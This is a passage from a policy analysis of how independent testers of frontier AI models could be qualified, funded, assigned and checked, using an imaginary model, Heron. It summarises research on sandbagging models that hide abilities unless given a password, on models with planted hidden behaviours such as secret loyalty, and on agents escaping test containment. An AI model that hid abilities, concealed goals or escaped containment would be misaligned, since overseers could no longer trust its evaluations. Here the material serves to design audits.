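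The case for one national rule is stronger for audits than for many other subjects. If three states defined independence differently, one developer might have to hire three auditors, and there are too few good ones for that. But the timing is poor, because states could lose working rules well before the federal replacements took effect. The Act's limits on states would apply as soon as it became law, while large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and the very largest would wait longer for an IVO.

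### Trahan's rewrite and the end of this Congress

The bill had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee by the end of July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Later that month, Obernolte told Saxena he hoped the bill would get a hearing in November and be included in a combined AI bill that could get a floor vote in December.

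Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, so Trahan had less reason to accept limits on the states in exchange for Republican support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that she was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If it kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would override California's current 15-day deadline, but the 48-hour deadline proposed there in November could stand. Trahan would also widen the incident-reporting rules and make companies disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited. These changes could answer the objections of the unions and advocacy groups, but they would remove the uniform national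 rule that attracted many of the bill's Republican and industry supporters.

The bill has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because its two main authors, Trahan and Obernolte, no longer agree on the text. The new House will have at least 259 Democrats, enough to pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. In the Senate the party will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. President Trump, who expressly refused to authorise compulsory licensing of AI models in his June order, could also veto the bill. Trahan can reintroduce it without Obernolte, but she will probably need other Republicans to make it law.

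## Who should qualify as a tester: the criteria compared

The table compares the conditions for testers in the FRONTIER Act's licensing plan, which Congress may never pass, with those in the rules that Europe, California and Illinois already have. "Required" means that the text sets the condition, "later rules" means that officials still have to write it, and "omitted" means that the text leaves it out. New York and Britain are absent because neither has yet set criteria for outside testers.

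| | EU notified body | Evaluator under the EU's Code | California IVO (SB 813) | Illinois auditor (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Required: in-house experts, whom an accreditor usually assesses | Required: expertise in the risk and experience of testing; the developer checks | Required: demonstrated expertise. Later rules: how to show it | Required: demonstrated competence, though nobody checks it beforehand | Required: adequate methods and qualified staff. Later rules: what is adequate |
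| Independence | Required: from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | Required: no control by the developer | Required: fees that don't depend on the result. Later rules: conflicts of interest | Required: no financial interest either way. Omitted: most other ties | Required: independence from the whole AI industry. Later rules: conflicts and funding |
| Security and containment | Required: secrecy. Omitted: containment | Required: information security. Omitted: containment | Required: adequate cybersecurity. Omitted: containment | Developer may restrict copying and removal of documents. Omitted: containment | Developer may impose security protocols. Omitted: containment |
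| Access rights | Required: documents and, where relevant, model and data | Required: "adequate" access, normally for 20 business days | Omitted | Required: necessary documents. Omitted: model and staff | Required: records, staff and systems |
| Reporting duties | Required: a decision on the certificate | Omitted: the Code binds only developers | Required: yearly report on methods and funding. Omitted: findings | Required: report to the developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | Required: report to company and government at least every six months |
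| Grounds for losing status | Doubts about competence trigger an investigation | No status to lose. Later rules: a proposed score | Conflicts, misstatements, poor records, weak cybersecurity | No status to lose | Six grounds, including failed models and obsolete methods |

All five regimes require testers to be competent, but none expressly requires them to find a fault that the examiner already knows about, as NVLAP's proficiency tests do. They rely instead on qualifications, descriptions of methods and, in Europe, an accreditor's assessment. In the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's lead partner also certifies in each report that the IVO was qualified to do the work. This gives the partner a reason to be careful, but the IVO is still vouching for itself.

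No column covers containment, although badly contained tests reached real organisations in the summer of 2026. In a policy framework published that June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that evaluators with privileged access should have security in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. That would help prevent the theft of a version of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, that lacks its safeguards. It doesn't clearly require the evaluator to stop Heron from reaching other people's computers, the kind of containment that failed at Irregular and UK AISI.

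The rules don't consistently link a tester's access to its competence. California will examine an IVO's expertise but let the developer decide what the IVO may see. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to unredacted documents without anyone having examined their expertise. The FRONTIER bill combines an examination with a right of access, and requires the IVO to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw.

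### A proficiency test for evaluators

Researchers have already built most of the parts of a proficiency test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe an exercise at UK AISI in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their real abilities, and another team had to identify them. Hiding an ability during a test is called sandbagging. An accreditor could adapt the exercise:

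1. Train some copies of an open model to hide an ability or a bad habit. The sandbagging models in the exercise performed well only if the prompt contained a password.
2. Confirm that each fault is real. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test. Otherwise, training might have destroyed the ability instead of hiding it.
3. Add harmless models with strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A laboratory that suspects everything would otherwise get full marks.
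4. Give the laboratory the unlabelled models, a fixed number of working hours and a stated kind of access.
5. Score missed faults, false alarms and the quality of the evidence.

The testing team misjudged most of the models, often by accusing harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such methods work. The models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because the other team trained them to deceive testers. But if good laboratories did equally badly in an accreditor's first round, a fixed pass mark would leave no accredited testers, so the accreditor might have to publish scores for a while before failing anyone.

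A test with a pass mark needs enough faults to separate good laboratories from weak ones. Suppose a laboratory has to find at least 8 of 10 faults. One with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would pass about 17% of the time. The second figure is uncomfortably high, because in four attempts the weaker laboratory would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

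| Test | Laboratory that finds 90% of faults passes | Laboratory that finds 60% of faults passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 independent faults, pass mark 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 30 independent faults, pass mark 24 | 97% | 2% |
| 30 faults in three groups of ten, each found or missed as a group, pass mark 24 | 73% | 22% |

The first two rows assume that the faults are independent, so that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. In the last row, this assumption is badly wrong. The laboratory then has to find all three groups to reach 24, and a test with 30 faults becomes less useful than one with 10.

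Evidence suggests that faults do come in groups. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

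The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it was above 80% on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A laboratory that relied on this tool would find many faults of one kind and few of another. An accreditor should therefore plant faults in several ways and report a separate score for each.

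AuditBench's models would make good practice material, but the researchers also released the training data, so a laboratory could prepare for them. The official test would need private models that the accreditor had checked itself. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found only seven that clearly showed their documented behaviour. An accreditor using the other six might have failed laboratories for missing behaviour that was barely there. The screened models were smaller than those in Sheshadri and colleagues' main experiments, where every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained original.

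Kane and colleagues also show why a certificate should state what access the laboratory had. In one experiment, ten kinds of prompt-based attack could not distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from clean ones. They then retrained a small share of each model's adjustable numbers on open examples of the behaviour, and the models that already had it learned faster. A tester can use this method only if the developer allows retraining and the tester already suspects a particular behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Retraining also worked in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, where a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, though it raised some harmless models' scores as well.

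A laboratory that passed a proficiency test with permission to retrain models would not have shown that it could test Heron through the public interface. Permission to use a tool also does not ensure that a tester can use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did better with its best prompting tools than with tools for inspecting a model's internals, partly because it often failed to turn useful evidence into the right guess. Human experts might make better use of the inspection tools, and a proficiency test could show whether they do.

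Good tests take a lot of time. The UK AISI exercise allowed 160 working hours for five models in its main phase, or 32 hours each. At that rate, a test with 30 faulty models and 30 harmless ones would take 1,920 hours, or eight weeks for a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. An accreditor could save time by planting several faults in one model, but finding one might lead the laboratory to the next, so the faults would no longer be independent.

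### Who pays, and who chooses

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent focus on funding. If a developer pays an evaluator directly, the evaluator can lose the whole fee by upsetting the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, to avoid repeating the mistakes of bond rating. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund financed by frontier companies. It describes philanthropy, which has partly filled the funding gap, as too unpredictable and small.

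A pooled fund makes evaluators less dependent on any one company. If six developers contributed equally and one withdrew in protest, evaluators would lose a sixth of the money. But all six would still share an interest in undemanding tests, and if they controlled the fund, they could cut off an evaluator they all disliked. Public money and an independent board would reduce that risk, though a government could also cut its contribution after an awkward finding.

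A levy would legally oblige developers to contribute, so none could leave. Lawmakers would have to choose what to charge for. California's proposed surcharge on auditors' fees would cost a company more if it bought a more thorough audit, whereas a levy on AI development spending would not. Each developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion in three years, so a levy of 0.1% would raise at least about $3.3 million a year from each, compared with the $2 million assumed for a thorough audit in the California example.

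Paying evaluators through a fund or levy would still let developers choose whom to invite, and even OpenAI's unpaid assessors need the company to invite them back. The government could assign evaluators instead, but the law would also have to give them access, since a developer could otherwise turn away anyone it disliked.

Anthropic supports several of these ideas. It proposes that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, and that they explore licensing evaluators. It also suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, so that developers could not choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic thinks a government evaluation service might eventually replace private evaluators altogether.

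These proposals would stop Anthropic from choosing its own evaluator, as it did when it brought in an embedded team from METR four months later. Anthropic could have organised a draw among willing evaluators, but no public body existed to rate them or run the draw.

A government agency that rates evaluators could mark down one that had embarrassed a company the government favoured, or reward one that caused no trouble. Publishing the criteria and the scores would make such bias easier to spot. The agency would also need published work to rate, and Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. In California, an IVO's yearly report need not include its findings, so a rater would learn little from it.

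A random draw also needs enough candidates. If three groups were qualified in biology and one had advised Heron's developer, the draw would be between the other two, and the developer would soon know both well. A draw would still be better than letting the developer choose, because the developer couldn't reward the more lenient group with more work.

Assignment probably matters most of the four arrangements, with a levy to pay for it if lawmakers will impose one. If they won't, developers could keep paying, as long as a public body chose the evaluator and set the fee. The Gujarat trial combined random assignment with a central pool, so it can't show how well either would work alone.

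Independence doesn't guarantee useful work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. A government-assigned evaluator might get complete records but very little candour. This is a reason to give the evaluator a right to interview staff, as the FRONTIER bill does, and perhaps to let developers also bring in their own evaluators.

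### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

People who know how to test frontier models often learned by working for or alongside developers. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. A law that excluded everyone with a tie to the industry might leave testing to people who had never examined a frontier model.

This objection is strongest against the FRONTIER bill's requirement of independence from the whole AI industry. A strict reading of that requirement might exclude even a laboratory paid from a fund that developers had paid into. The Under Secretary would probably have to read it less strictly or find public money for the first IVOs.

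The objection is much weaker when an expert can remove the conflict by selling her shares or agreeing not to look for a job with the company she is examining. California already bars a registered auditor from seeking, negotiating or accepting employment with a client while taking part in its audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Rules like these cost some experts money, but they don't shrink the pool of people who can do the work.

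She can't give up a past job. If she had to wait two years before testing again, the models she knew would have been replaced long before she returned. A narrower rule could permanently bar her from judging work she did or supervised, keep her away from her former employer's models for a year, and let her test other companies' models immediately. Those companies might object because they suspect her of favouring her old colleagues or worry that she will reveal secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic already fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. She could work alongside an evaluator with a different background, in line with the evaluators' letter, which asks for more than one organisation at each developer.

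It also matters whether a conflict-of-interest rule applies to a person or to the whole organisation. Anthropic would bar an evaluator with a financial interest in the developer, but would check for other major conflicts only among the individuals doing the review. A laboratory with one conflicted biologist could then send a different biologist who has no conflict. This is a reasonable way to protect a small pool of experts, provided the conflicted one doesn't supervise the work or edit the report.

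### One accreditation or several

A single general accreditation can let strength in one field hide weakness in another. Suppose a laboratory finds 95% of cyber and loss-of-control faults but only half of biology faults. If a test has ten independent faults in each field and a pass mark of 24 out of 30, the laboratory passes about 61% of the time. If a separate biology accreditation required it to find at least 8 of the 10 biology faults, it would pass that only about 5% of the time.

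The range of skills that audits require also favours separate accreditation. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines list expertise from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy and mental health, and call for audits to examine a company's internal incentives as well. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. An accounting firm may be better than a virology laboratory at this kind of audit.

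Separate accreditations require separate examiners and planted models for each field, and a small group might not be able to afford three tests. The dangers also overlap. An AI agent that escapes its test environment usually has to break through some computer security, so an evaluator who knew only about hacking or only about deceptive models might miss how one leads to the other.

An accreditor could reduce the cost by examining a laboratory's independence, security and records once, then testing its skill separately in each field. NVLAP's written scopes already work this way for other kinds of testing. The Under Secretary could take the same approach to the FRONTIER bill's single licence by having expert panels examine applicants in each field. The licensing rules would have to specify what happens to an applicant that passes in cyber but fails in biology.

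An accreditor can check a laboratory's skill more easily in some fields than in others. For cyber, it could plant a flaw in an invented program and check whether the laboratory discovers that a model can exploit it. For loss of control, AuditBench and the UK AISI exercise supply methods for testing whether a laboratory can find concealed behaviour, which is part of the assessment. Biology is harder because an accreditor shouldn't build a model that can help with a pathogen. It would have to hide harmless knowledge in the model instead, and a laboratory that found this might still be poor at judging dangerous advice. Accreditation could therefore begin with cyber, as long as nobody treated a cyber certificate as approval to test in other fields.

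### How often to requalify

Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER bill sets a fixed term for an IVO. California's registered auditors will pay an annual fee, but paying it won't show that they have kept up with the field. The FRONTIER bill relies instead on revoking the licences of IVOs with obsolete methods. Fathom praises the bill for leaving testing methods out of the statute so that IVOs can improve them. That flexibility is useful, but someone still has to notice when an IVO has fallen behind, and an IVO that could lose its licence has little reason to report it.

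Testing methods can become outdated quickly. Kane and colleagues published their retraining technique nine months after AuditBench appeared. The technique hasn't yet been shown to work in realistic audits, but if it does, a laboratory that qualified in the spring using only prompts could be well behind by the end of the year.

An accreditor could inspect a laboratory's finances, records and network every year or two, roughly as often as NVLAP's assessors visit. The laboratory's skill at finding faults probably needs testing every six months, using new models with planted faults each time. The FRONTIER bill sets the same interval for an IVO's reports. Anthropic also proposes it for developers' own risk reports, with a shorter interval if progress speeds up.

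But a good laboratory that is tested often will sometimes fail by chance. Over three years of six-monthly tests with 10 faults each, a laboratory that finds 90% of faults has about a 35% chance of failing at least once. With 30 faults in each test, the chance is about 15%. One failure should therefore lead to a second test, not immediate suspension. Two tries give a weak laboratory only about a 3% chance of passing the 30-fault test at least once, but a 31% chance of passing the 10-fault test.

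The longer test would take too much work to repeat every six months in three fields. At the UK AISI exercise's pace, it would take each laboratory 11,520 hours a year, or about six people working full time. An accreditor could instead set ten faults and ten harmless models in each field every six months, and judge the laboratory on its last three rounds. Each judgement would then rest on 30 faults for a third of the work, although a sudden decline would take longer to show up. The accreditor could order an extra round sooner if a laboratory lost its main specialist in a field, and inspect the network again after any escape.

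## What a national AI standards centre could do

A proficiency test every six months needs a steady supply of models with planted faults, which the laboratories taking the test can't build themselves. Building them is one of five jobs a government might give a national AI centre.

| Role | Staff | Law | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test methods and reference materials | Measurement scientists and experts in each danger | Little beyond a budget | Open models for most of the work |
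| Accrediting testers, or advising whoever licenses them | Assessors, and engineers who can plant faults | Authority to accredit, with a route for appeals | Laboratories' records, staff and networks |
| Testing models where secrets are involved | Biologists, chemists and hackers with security clearances | Power to demand a model; protection for trade secrets | Unreleased models without safeguards; secure computers |
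| Re-testing a sample of private results | A smaller version of the same team | A duty on testers and developers to keep evidence and hand it over | The exact version tested, with logs |
| Collecting incidents and revising methods | Investigators | A duty to report, and limits on how officials use the reports | Logs from developers and testers |

Of the centre's possible tasks, writing test methods needs the least cooperation from developers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which developers can't easily train on. Tests of AI agents need more work. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious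 mistake along the way. A standard method would have to specify which of the agent's steps to record and how to score them, including any cheating.

Some accreditors have begun working on AI, but not on the dangers of frontier models. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes a programme that accredits firms for technical testing and helps them find customers. UKAS, the British accreditor, is preparing to accredit bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. Neither scheme would show that a laboratory could test whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, helps users with pathogens. A national centre could run that part of the examination and give the scores to whoever issues the licence, such as the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act.

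Testing that involves secret information needs the most new resources. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says CAISI's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations. A think tank paper, IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an expanded centre with classified computing, a highly secure computing facility and procedures for obtaining a model in an emergency. The proposal would also exempt sensitive commercial information from freedom-of-information requests. That might reassure developers, but it would let the public see even less of the centre, which has already stopped publishing its reports.

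The centre could check laboratories' work by repeating a few tests from every report. This would work better than copying Gujarat's 20% back-checks, because pollution auditors take many readings, whereas a frontier laboratory may write only a few reports a year. If the centre re-tested one report in five, a laboratory that slanted a single report would have an 80% chance of going undetected. If the laboratory had slanted 5 of the 30 tests in a report and the centre repeated 6 at random, it would repeat at least one slanted test about 70% of the time. A gap between the centre's results and the laboratory's may only reflect better prompting, so the centre should ask questions before penalising anyone.

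The centre could use incident reports to decide which testing methods to change. For example, after learning that UK AISI's agents had reused one another's files, it could require testers to check that nothing an agent writes remains after its run. The House Science Committee has approved a bill on reporting AI flaws, its chairman, Brian Babin, announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* instead proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, collect information about dangerous new abilities.

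### Which jobs can sit together

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, bars an accreditor from selling the services it accredits. Suppose CAISI accredited a private laboratory and both tested the model Heron. If CAISI found that Heron gave little help with pathogens and the laboratory found that it gave a lot, CAISI might take the disagreement as a sign that the laboratory was incompetent. The laboratory would know this when it wrote its report. CAISI's inspectors would also see the confidential methods of laboratories doing the same work as CAISI.

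Developers might stop paying for private tests if a government centre tested models for free, even though the centre could argue that it sells nothing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also be biased towards its own results, whether or not it charged for them.

Separate units would solve much of this. NIST already divides its AI work between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026), and NVLAP accredits laboratories from inside the same agency. NVLAP could accredit AI testers while CAISI tested models, with different managers, staff and budgets. CAISI's scientists could still plant faults in models for the proficiency tests, provided they didn't decide who passed. On this reading, the rule bars a single unit from doing both jobs but probably allows one agency to do both if it keeps them well apart.

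At present, though, CAISI and NVLAP would not be fully separate, because the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director and hears appeals from laboratories that face losing their NVLAP accreditation. A laboratory that contradicted CAISI and then faced revocation would have to appeal to the person running CAISI. Congress could send these appeals to a panel outside NIST. An outside accreditor should also examine CAISI's own testing, because NVLAP would have a reason to be lenient with another part of NIST.

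The other roles combine more easily. NIST's scientists already make reference materials that NVLAP uses to check laboratories, so one body can both write test methods and accredit laboratories. The main risk is that the accreditor marks down a laboratory for using a better method than its own. Re-testing also fits with accreditation, since it checks the laboratories' work rather than replacing it. Collecting incident reports is awkward for a centre that tests models, because some incidents will start in its own tests, as happened at UK AISI in July. Another body should lead those inquiries.

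### Standards or testing

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants the US centre to concentrate on standards. FedScoop reported his complaint that the Biden administration "hijacked" NIST and made it "a safety model evaluation agency". In 2025, MeriTalk reported him as saying that NIST should work out how to measure AI and let each industry choose its own metrics. In January 2026 he spoke of "advanced metrology on model evaluation", the science of measuring what models do (Government Executive, 2026).

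This would suit NIST, because a good method can help thousands of companies and the centre can write one without asking a developer for an unreleased model. Banks can also judge what they need from a lending model better than NIST can. But no industry has the job of preventing pandemics, so either the developers would set the metric for help with pathogens or nobody would. Whoever writes the methods also needs to run the tests on strong models. Scale, for instance, found the weakness in models' refusals only by running DualChem on them.

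Kratsios has since become more supportive of testing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July, the week OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, he called testing models important work that needs money. He wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". They would bring current knowledge, but an evaluator who expects to return to OpenAI in two years has a reason not to offend it.

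In January, Representative Jay Obernolte called the evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported. A medicines regulator, for instance, could use CAISI's test on a chatbot that advises on doses instead of designing its own. This makes sense for uses that a regulator already oversees. But no sector regulator is responsible for Heron's pathogen knowledge before release, so somebody else would have to act on that result.

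Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee 29 to 0 in June. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice the current budget. Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

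### The Federation's two plans

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Because the auditors would do the testing, the clearinghouse would avoid the conflict between testing and accrediting. But a developer that disliked its auditor could opt out and stop paying fees, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to keep developers happy.

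The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 plan, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, would change the voluntary cyber reviews in Trump's June order. It objects that the NSA both helps set the secret threshold and decides which models cross it. No outside expert would catch the mistake if the NSA delayed a harmless model or missed a dangerous one. The plan would give the technical work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Universities or nonprofits typically run these centres for the government.

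If Heron's developer volunteered for a review, the Defense Department would assign it to one of these centres. The centre would test Heron against the classified benchmarks in an isolated environment, keep full logs and report each result as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The NSA's director would then decide whether Heron was a covered model. Allowing "undetermined" is a good idea because it keeps an inconclusive test from being treated as evidence of safety.

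The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which prints the plan in full, puts the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It estimates that 38 to 58 full-time staff could do 15 to 30 evaluations a year. These figures are rough, and the plan recommends a formal estimate.

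The Federation passes over CAISI partly because it may be too small to do that many evaluations within 30 days each. But CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026, or about 16 a year since 2023, on far less money. Those evaluations may have been shallower, and some covered models already on sale. The Federation's stronger reason is that the June order keeps the process among national security agencies, and CAISI isn't one.

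The research centres take no money from developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. A centre might therefore hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold made no sense. The Federation admits that its assessors would not be perfectly insulated.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. A partner would need a real role in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security and logs of how it used the model. A company could have business ties to the developer, but could not be chosen because of them. The Federation cites a cyber partnership that the government set up in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million.

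### Politics and voluntary access

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when companies are also told to hire their own evaluators. The government can check results against secret information and repeat a sample of private tests, but neither check is reliable if developers may refuse it. If CAISI re-tested only models that companies volunteered, a company with a doubtful private result could withhold its model.

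Political control worries people in both parties. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published results help other researchers and asked the White House to allow publication where possible. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that Kratsios thinks NIST needs to be "depoliticized". The administration's plan for this included removing references to bias and discrimination from NIST's AI risk guidelines. The Federation of American Scientists objected that researchers can measure bias and have documented it widely.

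Each side thinks the other has politicised NIST, so a promise of neutrality won't satisfy either. Congress could do more by requiring the centre to publish every result by a fixed date unless a named official gives a signed reason for withholding it. Protecting the director from dismissal may be harder. The Federation warns in its September plan that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies.

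### Heron under three designs

Suppose the law requires an outside pathogen test before Heron's release, and a Commerce Department official then has ten days to approve or block it. The test takes 20 working days (28 calendar days), as the EU's code suggests. Any government re-test takes 30 days. The other timings are guesses.

| Step | Centre as standard-setter | Centre as accreditor | Centre as examiner of last resort |
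|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a laboratory | 14 days; developer chooses | 21 days; centre assigns | 14 days; developer chooses |
| Private test | 28 days | 28 days | 28 days |
| Report | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Government test | None | None | 30 days, if needed |
| Official's decision | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 59 days | 66 days | 59 or 89 days |

As a standard-setter, the centre writes the method and supplies secret questions to the testing laboratory. Scale AI described its agreement with the US centre similarly, saying that the government would create benchmarks and independent bodies would do the testing. Heron's developer hires a laboratory that follows the method and finds little danger. The laboratory is the weak point, because it may have given up on difficult prompts too early, or the developer may have picked it for its leniency. The official would receive a report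 in the correct format and have no good way to tell whether either had happened. The secret questions could also leak if any laboratory could ask for them.

When the centre is an accreditor, a separate unit assigns Heron to a laboratory that has passed the centre's biology test. Suppose three have passed, but one has advised the developer and another is busy. Heron goes to the third, which is competent and didn't have to compete for the job. This design is most likely to fail because of a queue. If the third laboratory were busy for 90 days, the decision would come on day 135, and the centre would face pressure to lower its pass mark. A laboratory that was good at finding planted faults might also miss a different kind of danger.

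NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy, has recommended something like the third design. It wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself, as a backstop to independent auditors. In the third design, the centre tests Heron only if the private result depends on secrets, no laboratory is available or two laboratories disagree. Heron's output includes an unusual way to grow a virus, and the private biologists can't tell whether it would work. They refer the question on day 49, government scientists answer it by day 79, and the official decides by day 89.

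The laboratory's biologists may dismiss Heron's suggestion as nonsense, and never refer the question, because they don't know about the classified research that would make it alarming. The centre could avoid this by running its own secret test on every model from day 14. The test would finish on day 44, before the private report, so the decision would still come on day 59. But the centre would then need enough cleared staff to test every model, and would no longer be only a last resort.

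All these totals assume that nobody finds a fault. If Heron's filters failed, two weeks of repairs and a week of re-testing would add 21 days under any of the designs. An official who allowed no time for this would have to choose between blocking Heron and accepting the developer's word that it had fixed the problem.

### Accepting tests from other countries

Heron's developer will want to sell it in many countries. If ten governments each ran a 20-day test in turn, the last would finish after 200 working days. If they all tested at once, they would compete for the same few experts. Accepting one another's results would be much quicker.

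Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) when it appeared on 21 September. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance. The Finnish foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries supported the statement by October.

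The statement isn't binding and doesn't define a qualified evaluator. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at launch. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's to win over the largest companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international system to be very hard to create before the United States has its own. Lametti's coalition might persuade a company to show it a test report, but early access to the model would be harder to get, as Britain learned when Washington asked to test new American models first.

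Government testers already have a forum in the international network that issued guidance for outside evaluators. Its members include Kenya, according to AISI, and Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that by February the members had agreed on principles for objectives, transparency and reproducibility. They were still discussing what information to share and how to test whole AI systems as well as models.

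Countries would need the same scoring rules before they could accept one another's results. Otherwise, two governments could score the cheating in the same METR runs on GPT-5.6 Sol differently and disagree about whether the model had crossed a legal threshold.

Countries would also need to trust one another's laboratories. In other industries, accreditors examine each other so that a certificate from one country is accepted in another. AI institutes could send the same models, with deliberately planted faults, to laboratories in each country and compare how many faults each laboratory finds. A laboratory in Singapore that found as many as one in Britain would have a good claim to equal treatment.

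Secrecy is a harder problem, because if the NSA cleared Heron using classified benchmarks, Kenya's government would have to trust the result without being able to check it. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, so a foreign regulator might wonder whether CAISI would share bad news about an American model. A treaty could let a few cleared experts from each country inspect the evidence, but the US government would have to agree.

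Some testing would have to remain local. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker called for "minimum practical compatibility" in testing and incident reporting, and warned that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. Kenya might accept an American finding about Heron's knowledge of biology but test Heron's filters again in Swahili. It could also accept the finding that 4 of 200 attempts in English got past the filters, but decide that this was too many.
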